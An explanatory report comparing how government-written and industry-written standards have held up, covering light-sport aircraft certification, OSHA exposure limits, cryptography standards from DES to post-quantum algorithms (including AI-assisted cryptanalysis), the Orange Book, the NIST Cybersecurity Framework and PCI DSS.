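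In April 2009 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported that six aircraft of one model, the Zodiac CH-601XL, had broken up in flight since 2006, killing ten people. Buyers could get the model as a kit or as a finished light-sport aircraft. The board suspected flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart, and asked the FAA to ground the model and ASTM to strengthen its standard on flutter. Later that year the manufacturer called for structural modifications. The text of the standard was therefore probably deficient too. It was only five years old and its committee could revise it at any time, but no one had found the fault before the fatal crashes.

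In 2017 the FAA extended part of this approach to aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum weight of 19,000 pounds. Congress had ordered the change in 2013, after the industry complained that detailed and ageing design rules made it expensive to install new safety equipment. The new regulation specifies the results a design must achieve, such as giving the pilot a clear warning before a stall. ASTM standards describe ways to achieve those results, and manufacturers can propose others. The FAA accepted many of the first ASTM texts as written and attached its own changes to others. It also still examines and certifies each design, a check that the light-sport rule had dropped.

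In July 2025 the FAA widened the light-sport category, citing the category's safety record. It replaced the weight limit with a limit on stalling speed, and allowed helicopters, electric aircraft and aeroplanes with up to four seats. Manufacturers still declare their own compliance, but a new part of the regulations sets general safety requirements that the private standards must satisfy. Accident rates suggest that the category's first two decades were not a disaster, but they are a rough guide, because light-sport aircraft differ from conventional ones in their pilots, trips and age, and the FAA has to estimate the hours that private owners fly. The rates also cannot show how self-declaration will work for larger and faster aircraft, or whether the 2017 rules have made other small aeroplanes safer, since most of that fleet was built under the old rules.

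### Stale laws and quiet changes

OSHA's limits have stayed binding after becoming outdated, but this fault is easy to see because anyone can look up the toluene limit and its date. It is harder to see when the committee behind an up-to-date private text loosens a requirement, or leaves it loose, because the committee doesn't owe the public explanation that a court would demand of an agency. ACGIH's private minutes and missing company reports made this difficult to detect. There is little evidence of actual loosening, however. ACGIH raised only about six limits in four decades, and its critics complained mainly of limits that had been too high from the start.

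Making the law follow the latest private edition cures the staleness but gives the committee power over the law. Different agencies have handled this in different ways:

- **Automatic updating with a veto.** The infant products law works this way, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has used it to update its crib rule.
- **Whichever limit is lower.** FACOSH reported that the State Department followed ACGIH's limit whenever it was below OSHA's. If ACGIH raised its toluene limit from 20 ppm to 50, the department's limit would rise too, but it could never exceed the 200 ppm in federal law.
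- **A newer fixed edition.** The Energy Department told its contractors to use ACGIH's limits where they were stricter than OSHA's, but named the 2005 edition. That removed 37 years of delay and then started the clock again.
- **Reviews on a schedule.** The railway figures suggest that the White House's instruction to review cited standards every few years does not produce many updates when each update still needs a full rulemaking.

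The Navy gave priority to OSHA's 1989 limits, even though a court had struck them down in 1992. Employers can still choose to follow those limits because the court ruled only on what OSHA could impose.

OSHA has meanwhile fallen back on disclosure. It requires a chemical's safety data sheet to list ACGIH's limit beside the legal one, and it publishes tables comparing its own limits with stricter ones. On its website, it recommends that employers consider the alternative limits, because workers may be at risk even where their employer obeys the law. States can set stricter limits themselves. Oregon OSHA (2021) set an average limit of 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre for manganese, for which the federal rule has only a ceiling of 5. But each state has to go through its own rulemaking, and the resulting limit protects only workers in that state.

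The 1971 limits stayed in place because the agency had to justify changing them but not keeping them. With an expiry date, it would have to justify both. Expiry dates suit hazards that grow on a roughly predictable schedule, such as the weakening of cryptographic keys as computers get faster, but they could backfire for chemicals. If OSHA's limits had expired after ten years, the agency would have had to defend about 400 of them while completing fewer than two substance rules a year, and many would probably have lapsed with nothing to replace them.

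## How have government and industry cryptography standards held up?

Cryptography gives clearer evidence of how long standards hold up than chemicals or aircraft do, because the strength of its standards is measured in a common unit and the dates of their failures are usually known. An encryption algorithm, or cipher, scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. Anyone can attack a cipher by trying every key, and each extra bit of key length doubles the number of keys to try. A cipher has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps.

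Cryptographers call a cipher "broken" when someone finds an attack that is faster than trying every key, even if the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe. Most other people use the word to mean that an attacker can read the messages. The harm comes from practical breaks like these, but a theoretical break is often the first warning of one.

### The Data Encryption Standard

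In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked the public for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The bureau relied on the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate the design. The NSA had conflicting missions, since it both protected and intercepted communications.

The NSA both weakened DES and helped to protect it. According to its declassified history, the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The NSA also took an interest in the cipher's S-boxes, the lookup tables that do much of the scrambling. Nobody would explain how IBM had chosen the tables, so outsiders suspected a trapdoor. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which traces how small changes to a message spread through a cipher, and found that DES resisted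 it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM said in 1994 that his team had known of the attack twenty years earlier, had designed the tables to resist it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

The risk of DES's short 56-bit key was publicly known by 1977, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so searching all 2⁵⁶ possible keys (about 72 quadrillion) would have taken about nine days.

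A 128-bit key has 2⁷² times as many possible values as a 56-bit key. The same machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all, and a machine a trillion times faster would still need over 100 million years. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, each extra bit adds 18 months of protection, so 72 extra bits add 108 years. This estimate assumes that nobody finds a faster method than trying every key.

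The government reviewed DES about every five years and renewed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993, despite warnings that its key was too short. NIST withdrew it in 2005, seven years after a public search found a DES key by brute force. The scheduled reviews did little to retire DES while users had no standard replacement.

### AES and the open competition

NIST began looking for a successor in 1997 and drafted it differently. It specified what the new cipher had to do, including support for 128-bit keys, and invited anyone in the world to submit a design. Entrants had to publish their designs in full, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked the public to attack them. It narrowed the field to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard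 (AES) in 2001.

Members of a standards committee need one another's votes, which discourages them from pressing objections to a colleague's proposal. In the AES competition, by contrast, every team had a reason to look for flaws in its rivals' work, and cryptographers who hadn't entered could build their reputations by breaking a candidate cipher. NIST chose the winner itself, so the entrants didn't have to agree.

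AES has lasted well in the 25 years since it became a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the best earlier attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker would need the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing, which is impossible in practice, and the attack doesn't work on the full cipher.

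### A generator with a possible back door

The NSA had a much more direct role in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that systems use to make keys. According to Matthew Green's *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the agency developed it in the early 2000s. NIST published it as a standard in 2006, and ISO, an international standards body, also included it in one of its own standards.

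A generator turns a secret number, its state, into a long stream of output. Dual_EC used two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. If the state was *s*, the generator calculated *sQ*, released all but 16 bits of one coordinate as output, and used *sP* to make its next state. Someone who knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* could recover *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits. They could then multiply by *d* to get *d*(*sQ*) = *sP*, and from that calculate the next state and all later output.

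Working out *d* from the two points is infeasible, but whoever created the points could have chosen *d* first. The NSA supplied them without showing how it had chosen them. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly pointed out the danger in 2007. NIST advised against using the generator only after leaked NSA documents revived the suspicion in 2013, and withdrew it in 2014.

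The generator was slow and had few technical advantages, but it was the default in a widely used software library sold by RSA Security. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default. Nobody outside the agency has shown that it knew *d*, and Green warns that "you never really get absolute proof" of a back door. But the standard was unsafe either way, because its users could not rule one out. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered that intruders had tampered with its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point, apparently exploiting the same weakness.

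### The elliptic-curve seeds

A similar suspicion about NIST's elliptic curves turned out to be unfounded. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a public-key system, in which each user has a public key and a related private key. Users must agree on a curve, and in 2000 NIST adopted a set that the NSA had generated. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains, a published "seed" determined part of each curve, but the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. The agency could in theory have tried different seeds until one produced a curve that only it knew how to attack.

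Commercial rivalry had already made such accusations common. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recount that supporters of RSA, which a private company sold, made similar claims about an earlier NSA signature algorithm. Koblitz and Menezes suggest that the agency may have wanted an alternative partly because RSA's licensing fees were high.

In October 2026 an Anthropic team using Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA had started with the time on a computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. Valsorda explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that this method left little room for manipulation. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable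 curves that each starting time produced, it had only about a billion (2³⁰) options. The most serious theory of a back door had assumed 2⁷⁰. Valsorda could not explain why the published list skips about half of the valid seeds, but counting 16 curves for each starting time allows for those gaps.

The NSA supplied constants for two standards that were almost certainly harmless in one and probably dangerous in the other. Users could not tell the difference for years because the agency had not published how it chose them.

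### Wi-Fi, mobile phones and police radios

In 1997, the IEEE, a professional engineering society, published the first Wi-Fi security standard, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). A committee of engineers, mostly from equipment companies, had drafted it. Anyone could buy the text, but few cryptographers studied it before products went on sale.

WEP's original key had only 40 bits because the United States restricted exports of stronger encryption. The committee's design was also faulty, and a longer key didn't fix it. WEP combined the secret key with a 24-bit number that changed from packet to packet, which allowed about 16.8 million combinations. A busy network could use all of them in about five hours and then had to reuse them, which gave eavesdroppers a way to compare messages. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how to recover the key itself, and their attack needed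 only modestly more work against the 104-bit version that manufacturers were already selling. By 2007 researchers could recover a 104-bit key in under a minute.

An interim fix for WEP arrived in 2003, followed in 2004 by an AES-based standard that new certified products had to support from 2006. Old equipment stayed in use much longer. In 2005, thieves entered the retailer TJX's systems through a shop's WEP network, and they later stole more than 45 million card numbers. The payment card industry tolerated WEP until 2010.

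A5/1, the cipher for GSM mobile phones, is harder to classify as government or industry work. Europe's telephone administrations, most of them state monopolies, developed GSM in the 1980s before ETSI took over the work. According to the security researcher Ross Anderson, the signals intelligence agencies of NATO countries argued over how strong the cipher should be. West Germany, which had a long border with the Warsaw Pact, wanted a strong cipher but lost the argument. The key had 64 bits, but many operators set ten of them to zero, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 1,024. A deliberately weaker cipher, A5/2, went to export markets.

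The designers of the GSM cipher A5/1 kept it secret, but an outline leaked in 1994 and researchers extracted the full design from a phone in 1999. Cryptographers published attacks almost at once, and in 2009 a team led by Karsten Nohl released tables that let people eavesdrop with inexpensive equipment. ETSI had a stronger replacement by 2002, but many networks began using it only around 2013. A phone and a network must both support a new cipher before either can stop using the old one.

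ETSI also wrote TETRA, a radio standard from the mid-1990s that police forces, railways and power companies use. Manufacturers could see its ciphers only if they promised to keep them secret. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue revealed that one of them, TEA1, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. The 1998 DES machine, adapted to the task, could have tried all 4.3 billion possible keys in a twentieth of a second. ETSI attributed the reduction to export controls and denied that it was a back door. A patch cannot fix TEA1, so users have to switch to another cipher or add another layer of encryption. Later that year, ETSI decided to publish its TETRA ciphers.

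For all four ciphers with inadequate keys (DES, the original WEP, A5/1 and TEA1), governments had pressed for weaker encryption or restricted exports of anything stronger, so the last three were not simply failures of industry drafting. Export restrictions also continued to weaken security after the United States relaxed them in 2000. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many web servers into using the old export-grade keys.

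### RSA and planned expiry

RSA, invented in 1977, is an industry product that benefited from inviting people to try to break it. Its public key contains a number made by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who can factor that number can work out the private key. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them, according to Scientific American. The results gave the public a running measure of how long a key needed to be.

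RSA keys must be much longer than AES keys because factoring is far quicker than trying every possible key. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit RSA key in September 2026, and John D. Cook calculates in *New RSA number factored* that a key of that length offers about 74 bits of security. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic set a record by factoring an 896-bit number with Claude's help (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 graphics processors running for a year (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

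The formula behind Cook's figure implies that a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. That is roughly 900 GPU-years, or ten months on the same number of processors. The estimate is rough because one stage of factoring also needs a great deal of memory, but it is consistent with Weis's view that many organisations with large data centres could now break 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents have since found two ways to make such attacks cheaper. The same formula gives about a trillion GPU-years for a 2048-bit key.

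Most users had stopped using 1024-bit keys well before the 2026 factoring records. NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with them after 2013, and the companies that issue and check website certificates adopted a similar deadline. The switch was manageable because users could move to 2048-bit keys without changing the algorithm.

### The post-quantum competition

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at any practical key length. NIST therefore launched another open competition in 2016, for post-quantum algorithms, and accepted 69 entries for its first round. It published the first three standards in 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

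Attacks eliminated some strong candidates late in the process. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on a laptop, after it had survived five years of review and reached the fourth round. NIST called for additional signature schemes the same year, partly because most of its first choices relied on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

HAWK, one of the new candidates, had passed two rounds and two years of review when Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The Anthropic researcher directing the work was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had known such a symmetry would be dangerous but had not found it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions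 remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would require doubling the key size, and small keys were among HAWK's main attractions.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The designers helped to verify it, according to The Hacker News (2026), and soon withdrew their candidate. Wetmore (2026), writing for a company that sells post-quantum products, describes this in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* as the evaluation process working as intended. That is fair for HAWK, since nobody had to replace a deployed system. The process is less reassuring about the candidates that survived, because SIKE and HAWK had also passed several rounds.

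A competition that rewards speed and small keys can leave the world dependent on one family of designs. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on the structured lattices that underlie the winning algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside experts, judged that the attack posed no practical threat. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions. But the attack exploits the same structure that makes these algorithms efficient, and the group expects others to improve it. CIRG urged NIST to standardise schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

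### Does openness predict durability better than authorship?

The hypothesis is that a standard lasts longer if outsiders can attack it before adoption, whoever drafted it.

| Standard | Main drafters | Scrutiny before adoption | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES (1977) | IBM, with the NSA | Public text, secret reasoning | Public key search after 21 years |
| A5/1 (late 1980s) | Telephone administrations and governments | Secret | Public attacks once the design emerged in 1999 |
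| TEA1 (mid-1990s) | ETSI | Secret | Public break after more than 25 years |
| WEP (1997) | IEEE committee | Public text, little expert review | Key recovery after 4 years |
| AES (2001) | Academics, in a NIST competition | Open attack for about two years | No practical break after 25 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (2006) | NSA | Public text, unexplained constants | Warning after 1 year, withdrawn after 8 |

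Who drafted a cryptography standard predicts little about how well it held up. NIST published both the best standard in the table, AES, and arguably the worst, Dual_EC. Openness is a better predictor, since AES received the most hostile review and has lasted best, but several cases fit this pattern badly.

TEA1 went longer than DES before its first public break because secrecy hid its flaw. TEA1 was weak from the start, and any intelligence agency that knew the design could have read the traffic for decades. It would be fairer to measure the time until a capable attacker could first have broken each cipher, but that time is often unknowable for a secret cipher. Most people would measure the time to the first public break, which makes secret standards look stronger than they are.

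Some secret designs have also been sound. Midnight Blue found no comparable weakness in TEA2, the TETRA cipher reserved for European emergency services. The NSA designed the Skipjack cipher in secret and declassified it in 1998, and cryptographers have published no practical shortcut for breaking the full version. The protection that IBM built into DES is a similar example. Skilled designers can evidently produce sound designs without outside review, but their customers have to trust that the designs are sound.

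WEP shows that publishing a standard's text is not enough to make it secure, because its flaws went largely unnoticed until after adoption. Dual_EC is stronger evidence of this. Outsiders identified the danger within about a year, but the standard stayed in force because NIST took no action for another six years.

Comparing two standards from similar drafters gives some further support to the view that open review makes standards stronger. The Internet Engineering Task Force, where many participants work for technology companies, spent about four years on TLS 1.3, the 2018 protocol that secures web connections. It published 28 drafts and invited academics to analyse them, which exposed problems in time to fix them. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry consortium, developed its WPA3 security programme largely in private and launched it the same year. Researchers published serious flaws in WPA3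 within about a year.

These are a handful of well-known cases, and they differ in more than openness. AES came a generation after DES, with a longer key, better academic research behind it and no government trying to weaken it. The evidence still favours a narrower version of the hypothesis, that public review makes a standard more durable when skilled people have a reason to attack the design before adoption and someone has the authority and willingness to reject it.

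### Weaknesses that everyone missed

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that the public faced no immediate threat.

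The NSA told organisations to look for a list of algorithms that included 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious because the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an omitted algorithm may still be secure. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Bruce Schneier has since heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, the most common of NIST's curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense.

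If Valsorda is right, it made no difference who designed the curve, because the inference applies both to P-256, which the NSA generated, and to its main rival, Curve25519, which the academic Daniel Bernstein designed. Less than seven weeks earlier, Valsorda had concluded from the seeds that P-256 had no planted weakness. That can still be true, because an honestly generated curve may rest on mathematics that is weaker than believed. About 25 years of open study had not exposed the problem, at least in public, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about it.

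The fact that a standard has survived past attacks is therefore weaker evidence of its security than it used to be, since AI can now attack a standard harder in a week than human experts did in years. Ciphers that have had little scrutiny are probably most at risk. Mythos Preview attacked a version of LEA, a cipher in an ISO standard, with 13 of its 24 rounds. Its attack needed fewer than 2³⁰ messages, compared with 2⁹⁸ for the best earlier attack, and ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. People still have to check such results, and two researchers took nearly a month to verify the attack on reduced AES that the model had found in about a week.

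The open competition did leave a replacement ready. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to adopt them faster. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migrations by several years, to the first half of 2027. Many organisations will find migrating harder than lengthening an RSA key, because they must change the algorithm itself. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) therefore treats the ability to swap algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

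Independent cryptographers cannot yet review the new findings because the companies are withholding their methods. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the laboratories' AI research on cryptography. The agency reportedly wants researchers on any future work to hold security clearances and wants a "first look" at what they find. Withholding a working attack gives users time to switch to other algorithms. But until the methods are published, outsiders cannot check how much computation the attack takes or whether RSA and P-384 are safe to use in the meantime.

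## Did government cybersecurity standards demand more than industry ones?

General cybersecurity standards deal with everyday weaknesses that strong encryption does little to fix, such as shared passwords and software with known flaws. Nobody has found a unit for comparing these standards, as bits of key length are used to compare encryption. Still, three of the best known differ greatly in how demanding they are, and the US government wrote both the strictest and the least strict. The strictest is the Orange Book, a set of criteria the Defense Department used to grade computer systems in the 1980s. The least strict is the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST has published since 2014. It is voluntary and lets each organisation choose its own targets. The payment card companies wrote the third, PCI DSS, a detailed standard that they require shops to follow.

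### The Orange Book's grades

In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once. The armed forces wanted a single machine to hold secret files while serving people not cleared to see them. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes how the Defense Department first funded its own secure operating systems and then, in the late 1970s, decided to grade commercial products instead. Lipner took part in the early research, reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's secure-development programme, so he saw the system from both the government's side and the vendors'.

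A new centre inside the NSA published the criteria in August 1983. They sorted products into seven classes, each adding requirements to those of the class below.

| Class | Main addition |
|---|---|
| D | None; the product has not earned a higher class |
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, no leftover data from deleted files |
| B1 | Security labels that the system enforces whatever a file's owner wants |
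| B2 | A structured design that resists penetration |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design |

The labels in class B1 mattered most to the military. With these labels, an officer with Secret clearance could not open a Top Secret file, and a program working on Top Secret data could not copy it into a file that the officer could read. The second rule protected against malicious software as well as careless colleagues. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" because they expected vendors to move quickly to the higher classes.

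Teams from the government and its research centres examined each product, so vendors could not grade themselves or choose a lenient laboratory. The teams were willing to disappoint large companies. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 it received the lower C1 rating. According to discussions at the time, RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the machine too much. A competitor's product included the protection and earned C2.

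Evaluators also demanded more than the standard's text required. The Orange Book came from a group that had worked together for years and shared an understanding of terms such as "named objects", but other people had to apply those terms. Evaluators and vendors argued over what they meant in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding extensive design documents even for C2 products, for which the text required little. Vendors hired staff to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the vendors' own programmers.

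### Why few products reached the top

By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached class B2 or higher. Lipner's figures list 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, counting repeat evaluations of new versions. Fifteen were at B2 or higher, including four at A1.

Vendors could build high-security systems to government standards but could not sell enough of them. Digital Equipment cancelled its system in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave a B2 operating system away to a consulting firm. Businesses had little use for military classification labels, and even the military found them awkward. In a Navy experiment, an email system built on the underlying security model was almost unusable when people had to handle messages of different classifications.

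The government's most effective tool was its purchasing. A 1987 policy directed agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations rose to 17 in 1994, and it became hard for an agency to buy a major commercial operating system that had not earned C2. The policy worked partly because C2 required much less than the Orange Book's designers had wanted. Agencies could still pay for systems in the higher classes, but few did, and the government was too small a customer to change how the industry built its main products.

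*Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's retrospective for the Orange Book's thirtieth anniversary, praises the fixed classes as well-thought-out packages of requirements but notes that they fitted some kinds of product badly.

### The move to the Common Criteria

The American scheme accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. In 1999 the international Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The Common Criteria provide a standard way to state what a product should do and how closely an evaluator should examine it, rather than seven fixed classes. How strict an evaluation is therefore depends heavily on the separate documents that specify the requirements for each type of product.

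The Common Criteria required extensive paperwork, as the Orange Book had, with little evidence that it made products safer. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better than others. Under a national cybersecurity strategy, the Institute for Defense Analyses reviewed whether the American scheme was dealing with such flaws. The member countries eventually decided that detailed examination of a product's design brought no benefit, and moved to narrower tests of specified features. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost. Vendors still take part, and Microsoft (2025) prepared a 251-page document for the evaluation of Windows 11 and related products.

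The poor record of evaluated products is stronger evidence against the lower classes than the higher ones. Most major vendors sought C2 for their ordinary operating systems, so researchers had many chances to attack C2 products. Hardly anyone used an A1 system, so there is little evidence of how well one would have resisted attack.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because it led researchers and vendors to work on features that customers never used. Its clearest success was making logins, audit records and access controls routine, though he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

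Others wanted standards drafted by a body with wider interests than the military's. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) proposed a security foundation, independent of the government and funded from several sources, that would also address reliability and safety.

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote a history of these efforts for Microsoft to draw lessons for AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker argues that setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing to an answer, but has been "at best a partial success". Microsoft's summary of eight such histories, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, adds his point that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment and are hard to undo. The Orange Book fits that description, since its drafters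 built a standard for commercial products around the military's rules for classified files. Microsoft has a stake in the argument because governments evaluate its software and may regulate its AI.

### How the NIST Framework came about

The US government took almost the opposite approach in 2013. Congress had failed to pass a cybersecurity bill the year before, so President Obama used an executive order to direct NIST to develop a framework for power companies, banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. He told NIST to use voluntary consensus standards and industry practice as far as possible. NIST held five public workshops, where companies helped shape the text, and published the first version in February 2014. It made small changes in 2018 and larger ones in 2024.

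The original Framework had five functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. The 2024 revision added a sixth, governing, which covers how an organisation's leaders set and oversee its security strategy. The functions are divided into just over a hundred outcomes. An organisation's "Current Profile" describes which outcomes it achieves now, and its "Target Profile" sets out the ones it has chosen to aim for. The organisation then plans how to close the gap.

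A hospital might find, for example, that it backs up patient records but has never practised restoring them. It could add a yearly practice to its target or leave it out because it costs too much, and either decision would be consistent with the Framework. NIST also describes four tiers of increasingly formal risk management, but it encourages organisations to move up a tier only when the benefits justify the cost, and it doesn't set a passing tier.

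NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has no pass mark, partly because an executive order cannot impose new duties on most private companies. NIST could not punish a hospital that fell short, and organizations might have ignored a demanding text. Federal agencies have had to use the Framework since 2017, but they too choose their own targets.

### Is the Framework a standard at all?

The law professor Bryan Choi argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025) that NIST's recent software documents are not standards in the ordinary sense because they do not make anyone's practice more uniform. A company can claim to follow the Framework without changing anything, and nobody can use the Framework to tell good security from bad.

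Choi traces this to NIST's own experience. A 1965 law required the agency to write uniform computing standards for the federal government. NIST devoted nearly four-fifths of its direct funding for this work to standards and guidelines, yet published only 27 standards in the first ten years, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards and codes for counties. Standards took an average of three years to write in-house and five with an industry group. NIST sped up in the following decade, but private software was changing faster. In an earlier version of the article, Choi (2024) counted only seven new federal computing standards since 1995.

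Cryptography was the exception because encryption is a narrow task, and NIST can check whether a product performs it correctly. For software in general, NIST conceded in one publication that "No standard can guarantee the safety of a particular software system". Choi therefore interprets the agency's later reluctance to set requirements as an expert judgment that software is too varied for uniform rules, and advises lawmakers to take that judgment seriously.

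If Choi is right, more legal power would not have led NIST to write a much stricter Framework, because the agency still would not have known what to require. The history supports this view for rules meant to cover every kind of software and organisation, but less so for narrower settings. NIST has written more detailed security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and the Defense Department puts them in its contracts. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) sees procurement rules like these as a way to give risk frameworks force.

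NIST's authorship also obscures how much industry contributed. According to Choi, Microsoft led the work on a companion document about secure software development to prevent more rigid alternatives, and the result resembles Microsoft's own method. NIST later used the same broad approach for its AI Risk Management Framework.

### What flexibility achieved

Defenders of the Framework reply that a stricter document would have reached far fewer organisations. Choi concedes that it is popular, largely because it is flexible, and the US Chamber of Commerce has reported support from "broad swaths of the business community". The Framework also provides a common vocabulary, so a supplier and a customer who both use it can compare their plans even if their targets differ. Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House, makes a broader case for this approach in *What AI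 Policy Can Learn From Cyber*. She argues that cybersecurity "found its footing by designing for uncertainty" and turning good practice into adaptable standards.

The government has struggled to measure how widely the Framework is used and whether it improves security. In 2022, eight years after the Framework was published, GAO reported that the agencies responsible for only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors had determined how widely their sector used it. Agencies for four more had taken first steps, and those for the other nine had not. Agencies for only five sectors had identified improvements from using the Framework or begun to look for them, so federal officials could not say whether it had made critical infrastructure much safer.

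An older federal programme that used a similar method for agencies' own computers is a discouraging precedent. Critics called it a "paperwork drill", and reported security incidents rose by more than 1,120% between 2006 and 2014. That rise is weak evidence against the programme, because attackers became more active and agencies may also have become better at noticing and reporting attacks.

A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against data-breach lawsuits if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to the Framework or another recognised framework. Utah and Connecticut have since passed laws with similar incentives. Choi calls it "quite nonsensical" to use the Framework as a threshold for liability when it sets no threshold itself. A court could read "reasonably" as requiring some standard of care, but it would have to find that standard elsewhere because the Framework doesn't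 contain one.

Regulators can also punish poor security without relying on a particular standard. The Federal Trade Commission had announced more than 50 data-security cases by June 2015, according to NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, a review of how regulators hold companies to account. A firm that ignores the Framework may therefore still be penalized if it fails to take reasonable care of people's data.

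### The card companies' standard

Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed a council to maintain the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. It applies to everyone who stores, processes or transmits card details. The version in force in 2019 had 12 main requirements and 79 sub-requirements.

The card companies enforce their security standard by contract. A shop must report its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments, or it can lose its account. The bank must satisfy the card companies to keep its membership. No government has to be involved, but for a shop that depends on card sales, losing the account could be worse than most fines.

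Checks on compliance are weak despite the strong threat. Only businesses with more than about a million card transactions a year may need an on-site audit. The rest fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pay a scanning company of their choice to probe their website every quarter. As early as 2007, Vaas's *Security Experts* reported complaints that merchants were looking for the cheapest and easiest certificate. "The entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities," said Jeremiah Grossman, who ran a company that tested websites.

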